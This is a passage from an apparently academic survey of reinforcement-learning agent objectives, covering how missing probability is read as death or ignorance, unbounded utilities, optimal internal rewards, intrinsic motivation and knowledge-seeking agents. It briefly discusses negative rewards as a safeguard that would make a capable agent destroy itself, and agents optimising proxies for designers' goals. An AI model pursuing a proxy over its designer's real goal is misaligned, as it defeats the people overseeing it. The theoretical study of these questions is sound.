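∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

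This is the ordinary expectation if no probability is missing. Otherwise, the probability lost at x counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every continuation of x has utility at least b.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows the difference. Action 1 earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that no observation or reward arrives and the interaction ends. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

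Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. On the death reading, an agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. The value of always taking action 2 is therefore 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so action 1 is better.

On the ignorance reading, let W be the value of always taking action 2. Half the time the observation arrives, and the agent gets 2 × ½ = 1 and faces the same situation again at half the weight. The rest of the time the agent assumes the worst continuation, which pays 1 at every step and is worth 1 in total. So

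W = ½ × (1 + W/2) + ½ × 1

which gives W = 4/3, and action 2 is now better.

The two readings disagree because a reward of 0 is impossible in this environment. If it were possible, the worst continuation would give a reward of 0 forever, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings coincide whenever the possible rewards are nonnegative and include 0, which is why nobody had to choose between them for the usual form of AIXI.

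There is no decisive argument for either reading. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong reason to expect the missing probability to match an agent's real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. One alternative is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the remaining predictions to add up to 1. Always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, which is a serious mistake if the action destroys the robot.

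The readings also differ in which goals a designer can express. The worst-case reading gives an interrupted history the same value as its worst continuation. A designer therefore can't specify that it is better for the agent to stop than to carry on badly, or that the agent's destruction is worse than anything that could happen if it continued. The death reading allows both, because u assigns its own utility to each finite history. However, the worst-case value can be easier to approximate. If u is continuous and a program can approximate both u and the probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. On the death reading, this can fail when rewards can be negative.

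### Why negative rewards make termination attractive

Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that this holds if no probability is missing from the environment. Martin and colleagues show that when some is missing, and is interpreted as the chance of death, shifting the rewards can reverse the agent's choice. They consider an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death, which is worth 0. If rewards are nonnegative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every other action is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses to die.

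Subtracting 3 from the rewards in the perilous environment reverses the agent's choice on the death reading:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Missing probability read as | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | ⅔ |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −⅓ |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −5/3 |

An agent that always takes action 1 survives and incurs the full penalty of 3, while one that always takes action 2 incurs only 1 on average because it usually dies early. Under the ignorance interpretation, both policies incur exactly 3, since the penalty also applies to the steps the agent cannot predict.

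The reversal is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because adding a constant to u(h) for every history h, finite or infinite, does not change the agent's preferences. Adding a constant to every reward can change them, because it adds more to long lives than to short ones. The designer of a utility over histories must choose the value of death, which a sum of rewards implicitly sets to zero. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

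Agents that have to learn the risk face another difficulty, which is that they never observe their own deaths and so never see evidence that action 2 is dangerous. Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to the perilous environment and to a version in which action 2 is safe. If it takes action 2 ten times and survives, Bayes' rule correctly gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe version. An agent that always takes action 1 learns nothing about the danger.

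### Unbounded utilities

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of steps before a light first comes on, or 0 if it never does. A program that turns the light on at step 10¹⁰⁰ is not much longer than one that turns it on at step 10, so AIXI's mixture does not give it much less weight, but the resulting utility is vastly higher.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, turned this observation into a theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound computable from the environment's program, and that the agent's utility depends only on its infinite sequence of perceptions. It also assumes that, for any chosen level, a program can find a finite stretch of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that level. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite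 or undefined. If the utility is unbounded below as well as above, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses the fact that the largest number a program of at most ℓ bits can print grows faster than any computable function of ℓ, including 2^ℓ. For infinitely many environments, the utility times the environment's probability is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. In the light example, more evidence does not help while the light is off, because infinitely many of these environments remain consistent with what the agent has seen. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a simpler setting, that the expected value of a computable utility function converges if and only if the function is bounded.

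Wyeth and Hutter's agent avoids the problem because every continuous utility is bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and observations. The utility in the light example is discontinuous at the history in which the light never comes on.

De Blanc himself doubts the theorem's assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. A utility over histories also takes the agent's actions into account, but the same objection applies. If utility depended on the environment itself, the theorem would no longer apply, and whether expected utility was finite would depend on the particular utility function.

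Dropping the assumption doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, though. *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction that does not depend on what the outcomes are. Let X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, … be outcomes such that X₀ is worse than an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ is worse than an even chance of X₀ or X₂, X₂ is worse than an even chance of X₀ or X₄, and so on. Now consider the lottery

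½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

and replace each outcome with the even chance that is better than it. The total probability of X₀ is now ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, that of X₁ is ¼, and that of X₂ is ⅛. This is the original lottery. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, the lottery is better than itself.

One can avoid this problem by rejecting that principle for infinite mixtures, or by requiring beliefs to assign sufficiently low probabilities to extremely good outcomes. AIXI's mixture does not meet that requirement. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) defends unbounded utility in ethics and argues that it is compatible with a desirable decision theory. De Blanc mentions considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

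Bounding utility also has a drawback: no bounded utility function can represent a person who would always accept a 2% risk of immediate death in exchange for a sufficiently longer life. A comment on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* quotes someone who says, "I love life without limit or upper bound." Suppose immediate death has a utility of 0 and the utility of a life approaches 1, without exceeding it, as the lifespan increases. Some finite lifespan then has a utility of at least 0.99. Someone assured of that lifespan would refuse the 2% risk for any longer life, even one a billion times as long, because the gamble has a utility of at most 0.98.

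## The designer's objective and the agent's internal reward

So far, the agent has maximised the same function that scores its histories. A designer can instead score the histories with an objective utility and have the agent learn or plan with an internal reward that may differ from it. Sometimes the difference is a defect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes an agent that optimises a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. But a designer can also choose a different reward on purpose, because a limited agent may achieve higher objective utility that way.

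### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to define the best internal reward. Their objective is evolutionary fitness, but a designer's goal can take its place. The fuller statement is by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). For a finite set of environments, it amounts to

r∗ = arg max over r in R of Σₑ P(e) × E[F(h) | A(r), e]

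- A is everything about the agent except its reward, such as its memory, learning rule and search procedure. A(r) is this agent when it learns from the reward r.
- R is the set of internal rewards that the designer considers. They may depend on the whole history, provided the agent can represent them.
- P(e) is the probability that the agent will live in environment e.
- h is the history of the agent's whole life, including the mistakes it makes while learning.
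- F(h) is the fitness of that history, so F is a utility over histories.
- E[…] is the expected value, given the agent and the environment.

The internal reward r appears only in A(r), so it affects fitness only through what the agent does. Singh and colleagues require R to include a "fitness-based" reward, which adds up to F over a lifetime, so r∗ cannot, by definition, do worse than that reward. Their experiments test whether r∗ does better.

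The robot in the two rooms can meet its designer's goal more often when its internal reward differs from that goal. Suppose its fitness is the three-coin goal, its fitness-based reward comes when its total reaches three, and it plans only one step ahead. At the start, room B offers an even chance of this reward and room A offers none, so the robot enters B. It keeps choosing B until it finds coins, and succeeds seven times in eight. If its internal reward is instead 1 for each visit to A, it always enters A and always succeeds.

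Which reward is better depends on P. Suppose a wheel slip at the first step sends a robot heading for A into B with probability s. The robot rewarded for visiting A then fails if it finds nothing in B, so it succeeds with probability 1 − s/2. The slip does not affect the robot with the fitness-based reward, which was going to B anyway. The reward for visiting A is therefore better only if s is below ¼.

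If R contained every function of the history, the designer could reward only the best action after each history, and the agent would never need to plan more than one step ahead. But to find that reward, the designer would first have to solve the whole task. In the experiments, R contains only rewards built from a few simple features, and the agent has to learn the rest.

### Food, water and boxes

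Both 2009 experiments use a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. The agent learns by Q-learning, keeping an estimate of the value of each action in each state and revising it after every step. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. For each reward, Singh and colleagues tried several learning and exploration rates and kept the best result, so a reward was less likely to do badly only because the settings did not suit it.

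In the hungry–thirsty domain, one corner has food and another has water. Their positions vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfies the agent's hunger for one step, which adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

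Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was both, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty for thirst, and agents performed best when the penalty was 0.04. With some larger penalties, agents spent less time thirsty but ate too rarely.

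The boxes domain has two boxes, in corners that again vary between environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the food is available for only one step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The search covered 54,000 reward functions that depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

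In the second condition, the best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. It gave 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal. This made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. The agent spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open them, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. When food appeared, an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

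The best reward also led the agent to run between the two boxes, which usually takes less time than waiting for one to close. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly stayed near one box. With some rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Two rewards can express the same goal and rank all policies alike, yet produce very different amounts of fitness. A fitness-based reward can take any two values, as long as steps with a meal get the higher one. In the boxes domain, the best fitness-based reward gave hungry steps a slightly negative value. The agent's estimates begin near zero, so the negative reward pushes the estimate for an action it has tried without success below those for untried actions, and the agent explores more. In the hungry–thirsty domain, fitness-based rewards that gave hungry steps exactly zero did very poorly.

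Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs, to run a finer search for rewards in the hungry–thirsty domain. The evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 rewards, and the search slowed only a little when he added irrelevant variables.

### A reward that depends on the past

The 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues adds an experiment with a different kind of agent. A bird forages in three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. It would therefore help the bird to know which corridors it has checked since its last meal, but its current observation doesn't include this information.

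The bird treats each observation as a complete state. It counts what has followed each action in each state, builds a model from these counts and plans with it. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise. The second is a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 when c is 1, ½ when c is 2 and 0.9 when c is 10.

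| Internal reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

These results are averages over 200 environments. The fitness-based agent does far worse than one that moves at random. Once it has eaten a worm, its model predicts that there may be another in the same place and that untried actions change nothing. The next worm is always in a different corridor, so the bird waits in the wrong place. The recency bonus doesn't correct the model, but it keeps the bird moving through all the corridors. The weight on eating is small, but without it the bird would eat only by accident.

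### Why a different reward raises fitness

In the hungry–thirsty domain, the agent has limited time to learn. Q-learning passes value back from a meal one step at a time, so with a fitness-based reward, value has to spread back along the whole walk from the food to the water before drinking gains any. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile almost at once. The penalty helps wherever the food and water are, and the agent learns their positions. Singh and colleagues see this as a general division of labour, in which the reward captures what the environments have in common and the agent learns what is particular to each.

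An older technique, reward shaping, speeds up learning without changing which policies are best. It adds the change in some score to each reward, so the additions cancel over a run, much as the changes in utility did earlier. This is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates, and the effect fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that this is too weak for their experiments. An agent with empty boxes might stop opening them before the food arrived, and the foraging bird has to keep exploring for its whole life.

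In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) give the more general explanation that a separate internal reward helps because the agent is limited, and that the right reward depends on the limit. They tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. At each planning depth from 0 to 9, they compared the designer's reward for eating with the best mixture of rewards for eating and recency.

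At planning depth 0 the bird acts at random, so the reward makes no difference. At depth 8 or more it can always plan as far as the worm, and the designer's reward is best. At depths in between, the recency bonus helps the bird search until the worm comes within planning range. At some of these depths, the bonus helps at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In the limiting case, an agent can carry out any policy, knows the probabilities of the environments, and chooses the policy with the highest expected fitness. No internal reward can improve on this, because the reward affects fitness only through the policy it produces. Sorg and colleagues conjecture something similar. As printed, their conjecture equates the best limited agent with the best unlimited one, but their reasoning supports a comparison between two unlimited agents, one with the designer's reward and one with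 an internal reward.

"Unlimited" has to cover memory as well as planning. The bird that cannot see the worm can plan any number of steps ahead, but it still does worse than chance because it lacks memory. In longer runs of that environment, an agent with the best internal reward got 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that also tracked which corridors it had checked got 0.1153, so the internal reward made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

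The best internal reward also depends on the agent's beliefs. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a utility function that values only descendants is best for an agent that fully understands the world. An agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate things such as food and sex. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, could therefore benefit from an internal reward, because its beliefs come from the lengths of programs and may differ from the designer's P. If one action is deadly in every environment the designer expects, a penalty for that action could save an agent that would otherwise try it.

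Sorg and colleagues also tested agents with other limits. In one environment, the agent's location sensor cannot distinguish the two squares of a dark room. With the designer's reward, the agent repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalises places where the model makes errors. With this reward, the agent takes the long way round and raises its intake from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. The most any agent could get without using the room is 0.0903.

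Sorg and colleagues then used the same reward in an environment where a fan blows the agent off course. The agent got 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned to the fan and 0.0335 with the designer's reward. An internal reward can therefore work in a related environment if the agent has similar trouble in both.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Which rewards work best can depend on how the agent learns. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to the hungry–thirsty domain, with lives of 200 steps, and tested 5,196 rewards under different learning settings. They ranked the rewards by how often the agent was not hungry, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation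 of 0.07. For other changes in the discount factor or learning rate, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. A smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

Most of these rewards were arbitrary, so a designer may not care how the poor ones rank, but the best reward usually changed too. In 16 of 18 comparisons between discount factors or learning rates, the best reward for one setting did significantly better in that setting than a leading reward from another setting. Two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, were an exception because they shared the same best reward, which was simply 1 for each step without hunger. A separate internal reward is thus not always an improvement, at least among the 107 tested.

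Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward and a learning algorithm for this task. Nearly all (97%) changed the reward from the plain measure of success, although the available algorithms could learn from that measure. Of the 22 whose results could be tested for overfitting, 15 had rejected a reward that worked much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly easy to fail, since a reward that suits the designer's own algorithm may reasonably do worse with another.

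More seriously, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not perform the task in every layout. Most participants rated how good each state seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because thirst seemed worse than hunger. An ideal agent with this reward stays at the water and drinks forever.

Such a reward isn't necessarily a mistake under the definition of r∗, because it only has to make one particular agent score well, and a weak learner may never discover that drinking forever yields more reward. But if the designer later improves the learner, fitness falls. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and compare agents, and another as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm.

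*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) applies the optimal reward framework to a "self-aware" agent that searches a 7 × 7 grid for food. The agent gets an objective reward of 1 for each step on the food's square. Its internal reward starts from the "happiness" function in *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022), which combines the objective reward with two comparisons, one between the outcome and what the agent expected, and one between the outcome and the level to which the agent aspires. Petrowski and Gašić then subtract a "pain" term, the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in pain, which it infers from whether its recent happiness was negative.

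They used two models of pain, "normal" and "chronic", and searched 312,130 internal rewards in each of two environments. These are some of the best results, as average totals of objective reward over 300 lives:

| Internal reward | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Objective reward and normal pain | 2,280 | 3,102 |
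| Objective reward and chronic pain | 2,266 | 4,143 |
| All happiness terms, no pain | 2,291 | 4,195 |
| All happiness terms and normal pain | 2,311 | 4,210 |
| All happiness terms and chronic pain | 2,301 | 4,236 |

Petrowski and Gašić attribute the gains to self-awareness, but the chronic model supports a simpler explanation. In that model, negative happiness has a probability of 60% whether or not the agent is in pain, so it provides no evidence about pain, and the estimated probability of pain stays at about 0.78 throughout the agent's life. The chronic agent therefore just subtracts a constant from every reward, and Petrowski and Gašić describe its pain as approximately a constant deduction. All lives in an environment have the same length, so this deduction cannot change which policy is best. It probably helps by encouraging exploration, as the slightly negative reward for hunger does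 in the boxes domain. The normal model responds to events, but once the reward includes all the happiness terms, either kind of pain adds less than 1%.

The chronic agent also shows why a designer should not judge an agent by its internal reward. When the internal reward combined the objective reward, expectations and pain, the chronic agent collected more food than the normal one in the changing environment (4,215 versus 3,814), but its total "well-being" was negative.

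### Three meanings of "subjective"

Writers use "subjective" for different properties of a reward or goal. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if it consists of a designer's preferences over histories of what the designer observes. For example, a camera might show the designer scratches on the floor that a robot cannot detect. The designer computes a reward from the images and sends it to the robot. The Markov reward theorem still applies, but the five axioms now concern the designer's histories. The designer can also apply the discounts before sending the rewards, so the agent only has to add them up.

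Petrowski and Gašić call a reward subjective if the agent learns from it and objective if they use it to compare agents. Their subjective reward is the internal reward of Singh and colleagues. It may well be objective in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, as it is for a robot that learns from the reward for avoiding scratches.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) calls an objective subjective if it depends on features of the agent. His main example is expected prediction error, roughly how far the agent expects results to exceed its own current estimates. Two agents with the same history but different estimates can therefore assign different values to the same prospect. He does not regard learned rewards as truly subjective if a measure of task performance determines them. By that standard, r∗ is not truly subjective either, because fitness determines which reward the agent gets.

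| Quantity | Can the agent compute it from its own observations? | Does the agent learn from it? | Can it differ between agents with the same history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for coins that the robot sees | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward for avoiding scratches that only the designer sees | No | Yes | No |
| The foraging bird's recency bonus | Yes, with memory | Yes | No |
| Expected prediction error | Only with its own estimates | Yes | Yes |
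| A score that the designer keeps private | No | No | No |

### Are intrinsic and extrinsic rewards different in kind?

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated if an animal does it for a specific result, such as food, and intrinsically motivated if the animal does it for its own sake. The term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. Clark Hull's earlier theory implied that such behaviour becomes rewarding only through association with food or other basic needs. Singh and colleagues explain that the evidence went against this, since children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned the association, and exploration keeps its appeal even when it is no longer paired with food. Evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself.

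Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they contributed to evolutionary fitness, which is why both exist. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is identical to it. Asking whether a reward comes from inside or outside the animal doesn't help distinguish the two kinds, because all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body and depend on both its own state and its surroundings.

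Their own examples don't fit this scale well. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet when the boxes contain food, opening one comes a single step before a meal, while an agent that has just drunk still has to walk to the food. Opening a box is further from fitness than drinking only when the boxes are empty. Something other than distance from fitness must explain why drinking seems extrinsic and playing with boxes seems intrinsic.

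*What are intrinsic motivations?* (Baldassarre, 2011) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations on biological grounds. Extrinsic motivations, such as hunger, produce learning signals from the regulation of the body and directly increase fitness. Intrinsic motivations produce learning signals from events within the brain and lead to knowledge and skills that increase fitness later. This distinction classes thirst as extrinsic, as ordinary usage does, but it is less helpful for artificial agents, which may have no body to regulate.

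A structural distinction is easier to apply. According to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), an extrinsic reward is a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience of the environment. Hunger can therefore be internal and still extrinsic. In the foraging experiment, this makes the reward for eating extrinsic and the recency bonus intrinsic. The reward for opening boxes is also extrinsic because it depends only on the current state, even though it produces what looks like play. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts a reward as intrinsic if one can compute it solely from what the agent observes in its lifetime, which includes a reward for any coins the robot can see.

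Singh and colleagues' claim is convincing as an account of why rewards evolve, since a reward can contribute to fitness more or less directly. It still allows for sharp differences in how agents compute their rewards, but those differences depend partly on what counts as the state. If the foraging bird's state included the time since it last took each action in each place, the recency bonus would be a fixed function of the state, just like the reward for eating.

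## Novelty, surprise and information gain as utilities

The foraging bird's recency bonus rewards it for doing what it hasn't done lately. Other exploratory motives reward visits to unfamiliar places, unexpected observations, or changes in the agent's beliefs. Each of these can be a function of the history if the agent's initial beliefs and update rule are fixed. But some popular versions score a policy as a whole, and no utility over histories can represent them.

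### Three motives and three coins

The simplest novelty bonus gives the agent 1/√n for its nth visit to a place, so the first four visits bring 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5. The utility of a history is the sum of these bonuses. The robot gets 2.28 for three visits to room A, but 2.71 for two visits to one room and one to the other, in any order. In a longer run, it would divide its time equally between the rooms.

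The square root comes from statistics, because the typical error in an estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, a thesis with browser demonstrations of AIXI and its relatives, describes a well-known rule that uses this fact. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

estimated average reward + C × √(log T / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the action, T is its lifetime and C is a constant. In this rule the bonus only guides the agent's choices. It is not part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

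Surprise depends on what the agent expected. Let ρ be the agent's initial beliefs about which observations will follow which actions. The surprise of a history is

S(h) = −log₂ ρ(o₁…oₙ | a₁…aₙ)

This is also the sum of the surprises at each step, each calculated after the agent has learned from the earlier steps. An observation with probability ½ adds one bit, and one with probability ¼ adds two. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the actions because otherwise S would depend on the policy, and an agent could increase it by acting at random.

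Information gain measures how much the agent has learned about which environment it is in. If w(ν) is the initial probability of hypothesis ν and w(ν | h) is its probability after the history h, then

G(h) = H(w) − H(w(· | h)), where H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when the agent is certain.

Three coins show how the motives differ. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The third is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time.

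| Coin | Expected surprise at flips 1, 2 and 100 | Expected information gain at flips 1, 2 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 90% heads or 90% tails | 1, 0.68, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.21, 0.00 |

Every flip of the fair coin gives one bit of surprise and no information, while the second coin gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information, but only once. A novelty bonus for flipping a coin is the same for all three coins, at 1 for the first flip, 0.71 for the second and 0.1 for the hundredth.

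In every row, expected surprise is expected information gain plus noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. For the third coin, the noise is 0.47 bits per flip, so total expected surprise grows without limit as the agent keeps flipping. The total information gained can't exceed one bit, because the agent began with only one bit of uncertainty.

Many writers instead measure information gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of w(ν | h) × log₂[w(ν | h) / w(ν)], which measures how far beliefs have moved. The two measures can disagree about a particular observation. Suppose the third coin lands heads and then tails. The first flip moves the agent's beliefs from 50–50 to 90–10, and the second moves them back. Entropy rises at the second flip, so the gain is −0.53 bits, but the divergence is +0.74 bits because the beliefs moved a long way.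 Before the second flip, both measures have an expected value of 0.21 bits. Aslanides's derivation shows that the expected values agree in general, so an agent that plans with its own beliefs can use either measure.

The designer must also choose whether surprise is good or bad. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, require rewards to add up across events and to be higher for more probable events. The reward of an event must then be a positive multiple of the logarithm of its probability, which makes surprise a loss. Each flip of the fair coin now has a reward of minus one bit. The second requirement makes sense for an observer who infers what a system prefers from what it tends to do, but a curious agent would reject it.

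### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau developed the idea of a knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), following his work with Ring. Unlike AIXI, this agent needs no external source of rewards, because its utility comes from its own predictions. If p is the probability the agent assigned to the observation it has just received, its utility is −log p in the "Shannon" version and −p in the "Square" version. Both utilities are higher for less probable observations, but −p never exceeds 0, while −log p has no upper limit.

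This works well if nothing in the environment is random. Each hypothesis then predicts one observation with certainty, so the agent is unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. The noise is therefore zero, and expected surprise equals expected information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in deterministic computable environments such agents are "strongly asymptotically optimal", meaning that the gap between their value and the best possible value almost surely shrinks to zero. It also reports that an agent may fail to seek knowledge, even without randomness, if it does not rescale its predictions to add up to 1.

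The equivalence fails in noisy environments. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and at each one can either open one of 20 boxes or watch a detuned television. Each box is equally likely to hold a coin or be empty, and its contents never change. The television shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, and the robot knows this. Opening a new box gives one bit of surprise, and each step of television gives ten. A robot that opens every box and then watches television for the remaining 80 steps gets 820 bits, but one that only watches television gets 1,000. The Shannon agent therefore never opens a box. The Square agent doesn't either, since its utility is about −0.001 for a picture and −0.5 for a new box.

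In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledges that his earlier agent may treat noise as information and stare at the screen for ever. A novelty bonus can have a milder form of this problem, depending on what the designer counts. If the designer counts pictures, about 95 of the first 100 will be new, and the average picture will take about 100,000 steps to appear 100 times. If the designer counts visits to the television, the bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 steps.

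In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, opens all 20 boxes and gains 20 bits. The pictures do not change its beliefs, so it has no reason to watch them. If it did not know that the pictures were random, it would watch for a while to find out, as with the third coin, but it would gain less and less information from watching.

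Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. An agent in such a trap has little left to learn, so curiosity alone can make it cautious.

KL-KSA may never become certain about its environment. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and there is always another hypothesis like it with a later date.

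Aslanides tested all three agents in a 10 × 10 maze with a tile that produced random observations. The Shannon and Square agents kept seeking the random observations and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that their general utility over histories covers the Shannon and Square agents. The Shannon agent's utility can be unbounded even with discounting, and is then not continuous. Its expected discounted value is still finite, because with k possible observations the agent can expect at most log₂ k bits of surprise at each step.

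### Motives that belong to the policy

We can check whether an exploratory motive is an expected utility by mixing two policies. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before its first step and follows one policy on heads and another on tails. The probability of each history is then the average of its probabilities under the two policies. So if a policy's value is the expected value of a fixed function of the history, the mixture's value must be the average of the two policies' values.

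The best-known motive that fails this test comes from Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They wanted an agent with no task to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states of its environment. For each policy they calculate the average share of time spent in each state, and they maximise the entropy of these shares. (They give later visits less weight, but equal weights make the arithmetic simpler.)

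For the robot, always visiting A and always visiting B both have an entropy of zero. If it chooses between these policies by tossing a coin, half of its visits are to A on average, and the entropy is one bit. An expected utility would have to give this mixture a value of zero, because both policies have a value of zero. The robot is indifferent between the two policies but strictly prefers the mixture, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. Extra memory or richer observations would not help, because no function of the history has this entropy as its expected value.

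Hazan and colleagues get round this by changing the reward as the algorithm runs. They start with some policy and give a higher reward to the states that it rarely visits. They then find the best policy for this reward, mix it in with a small probability, and recalculate the reward. If the robot starts with "always A", B gets the higher reward, so the next policy added to the mixture is "always B". Each round is an ordinary reward problem, but none of these rewards alone expresses the whole goal.

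Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, propose calculating the entropy separately for each run and then taking the expected value. This version is an expected utility, because the visits in a run are part of its history. With two steps, the two versions compare as follows:

| Policy | Entropy of the average visits | Expected entropy of one run |
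|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between always A and always B | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1 |

The single-run version can never exceed the average version, and it requires a different kind of policy. Mutti and colleagues imagine an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit both. If its policy depends only on its current position, and not on the time or on where it has been, the best it can do is choose a room at random each time it reaches the middle. Its visits are then even on average, but in half of its runs it visits one room twice and misses the other. An agent that remembers which room it visited first can go to the other one every time.

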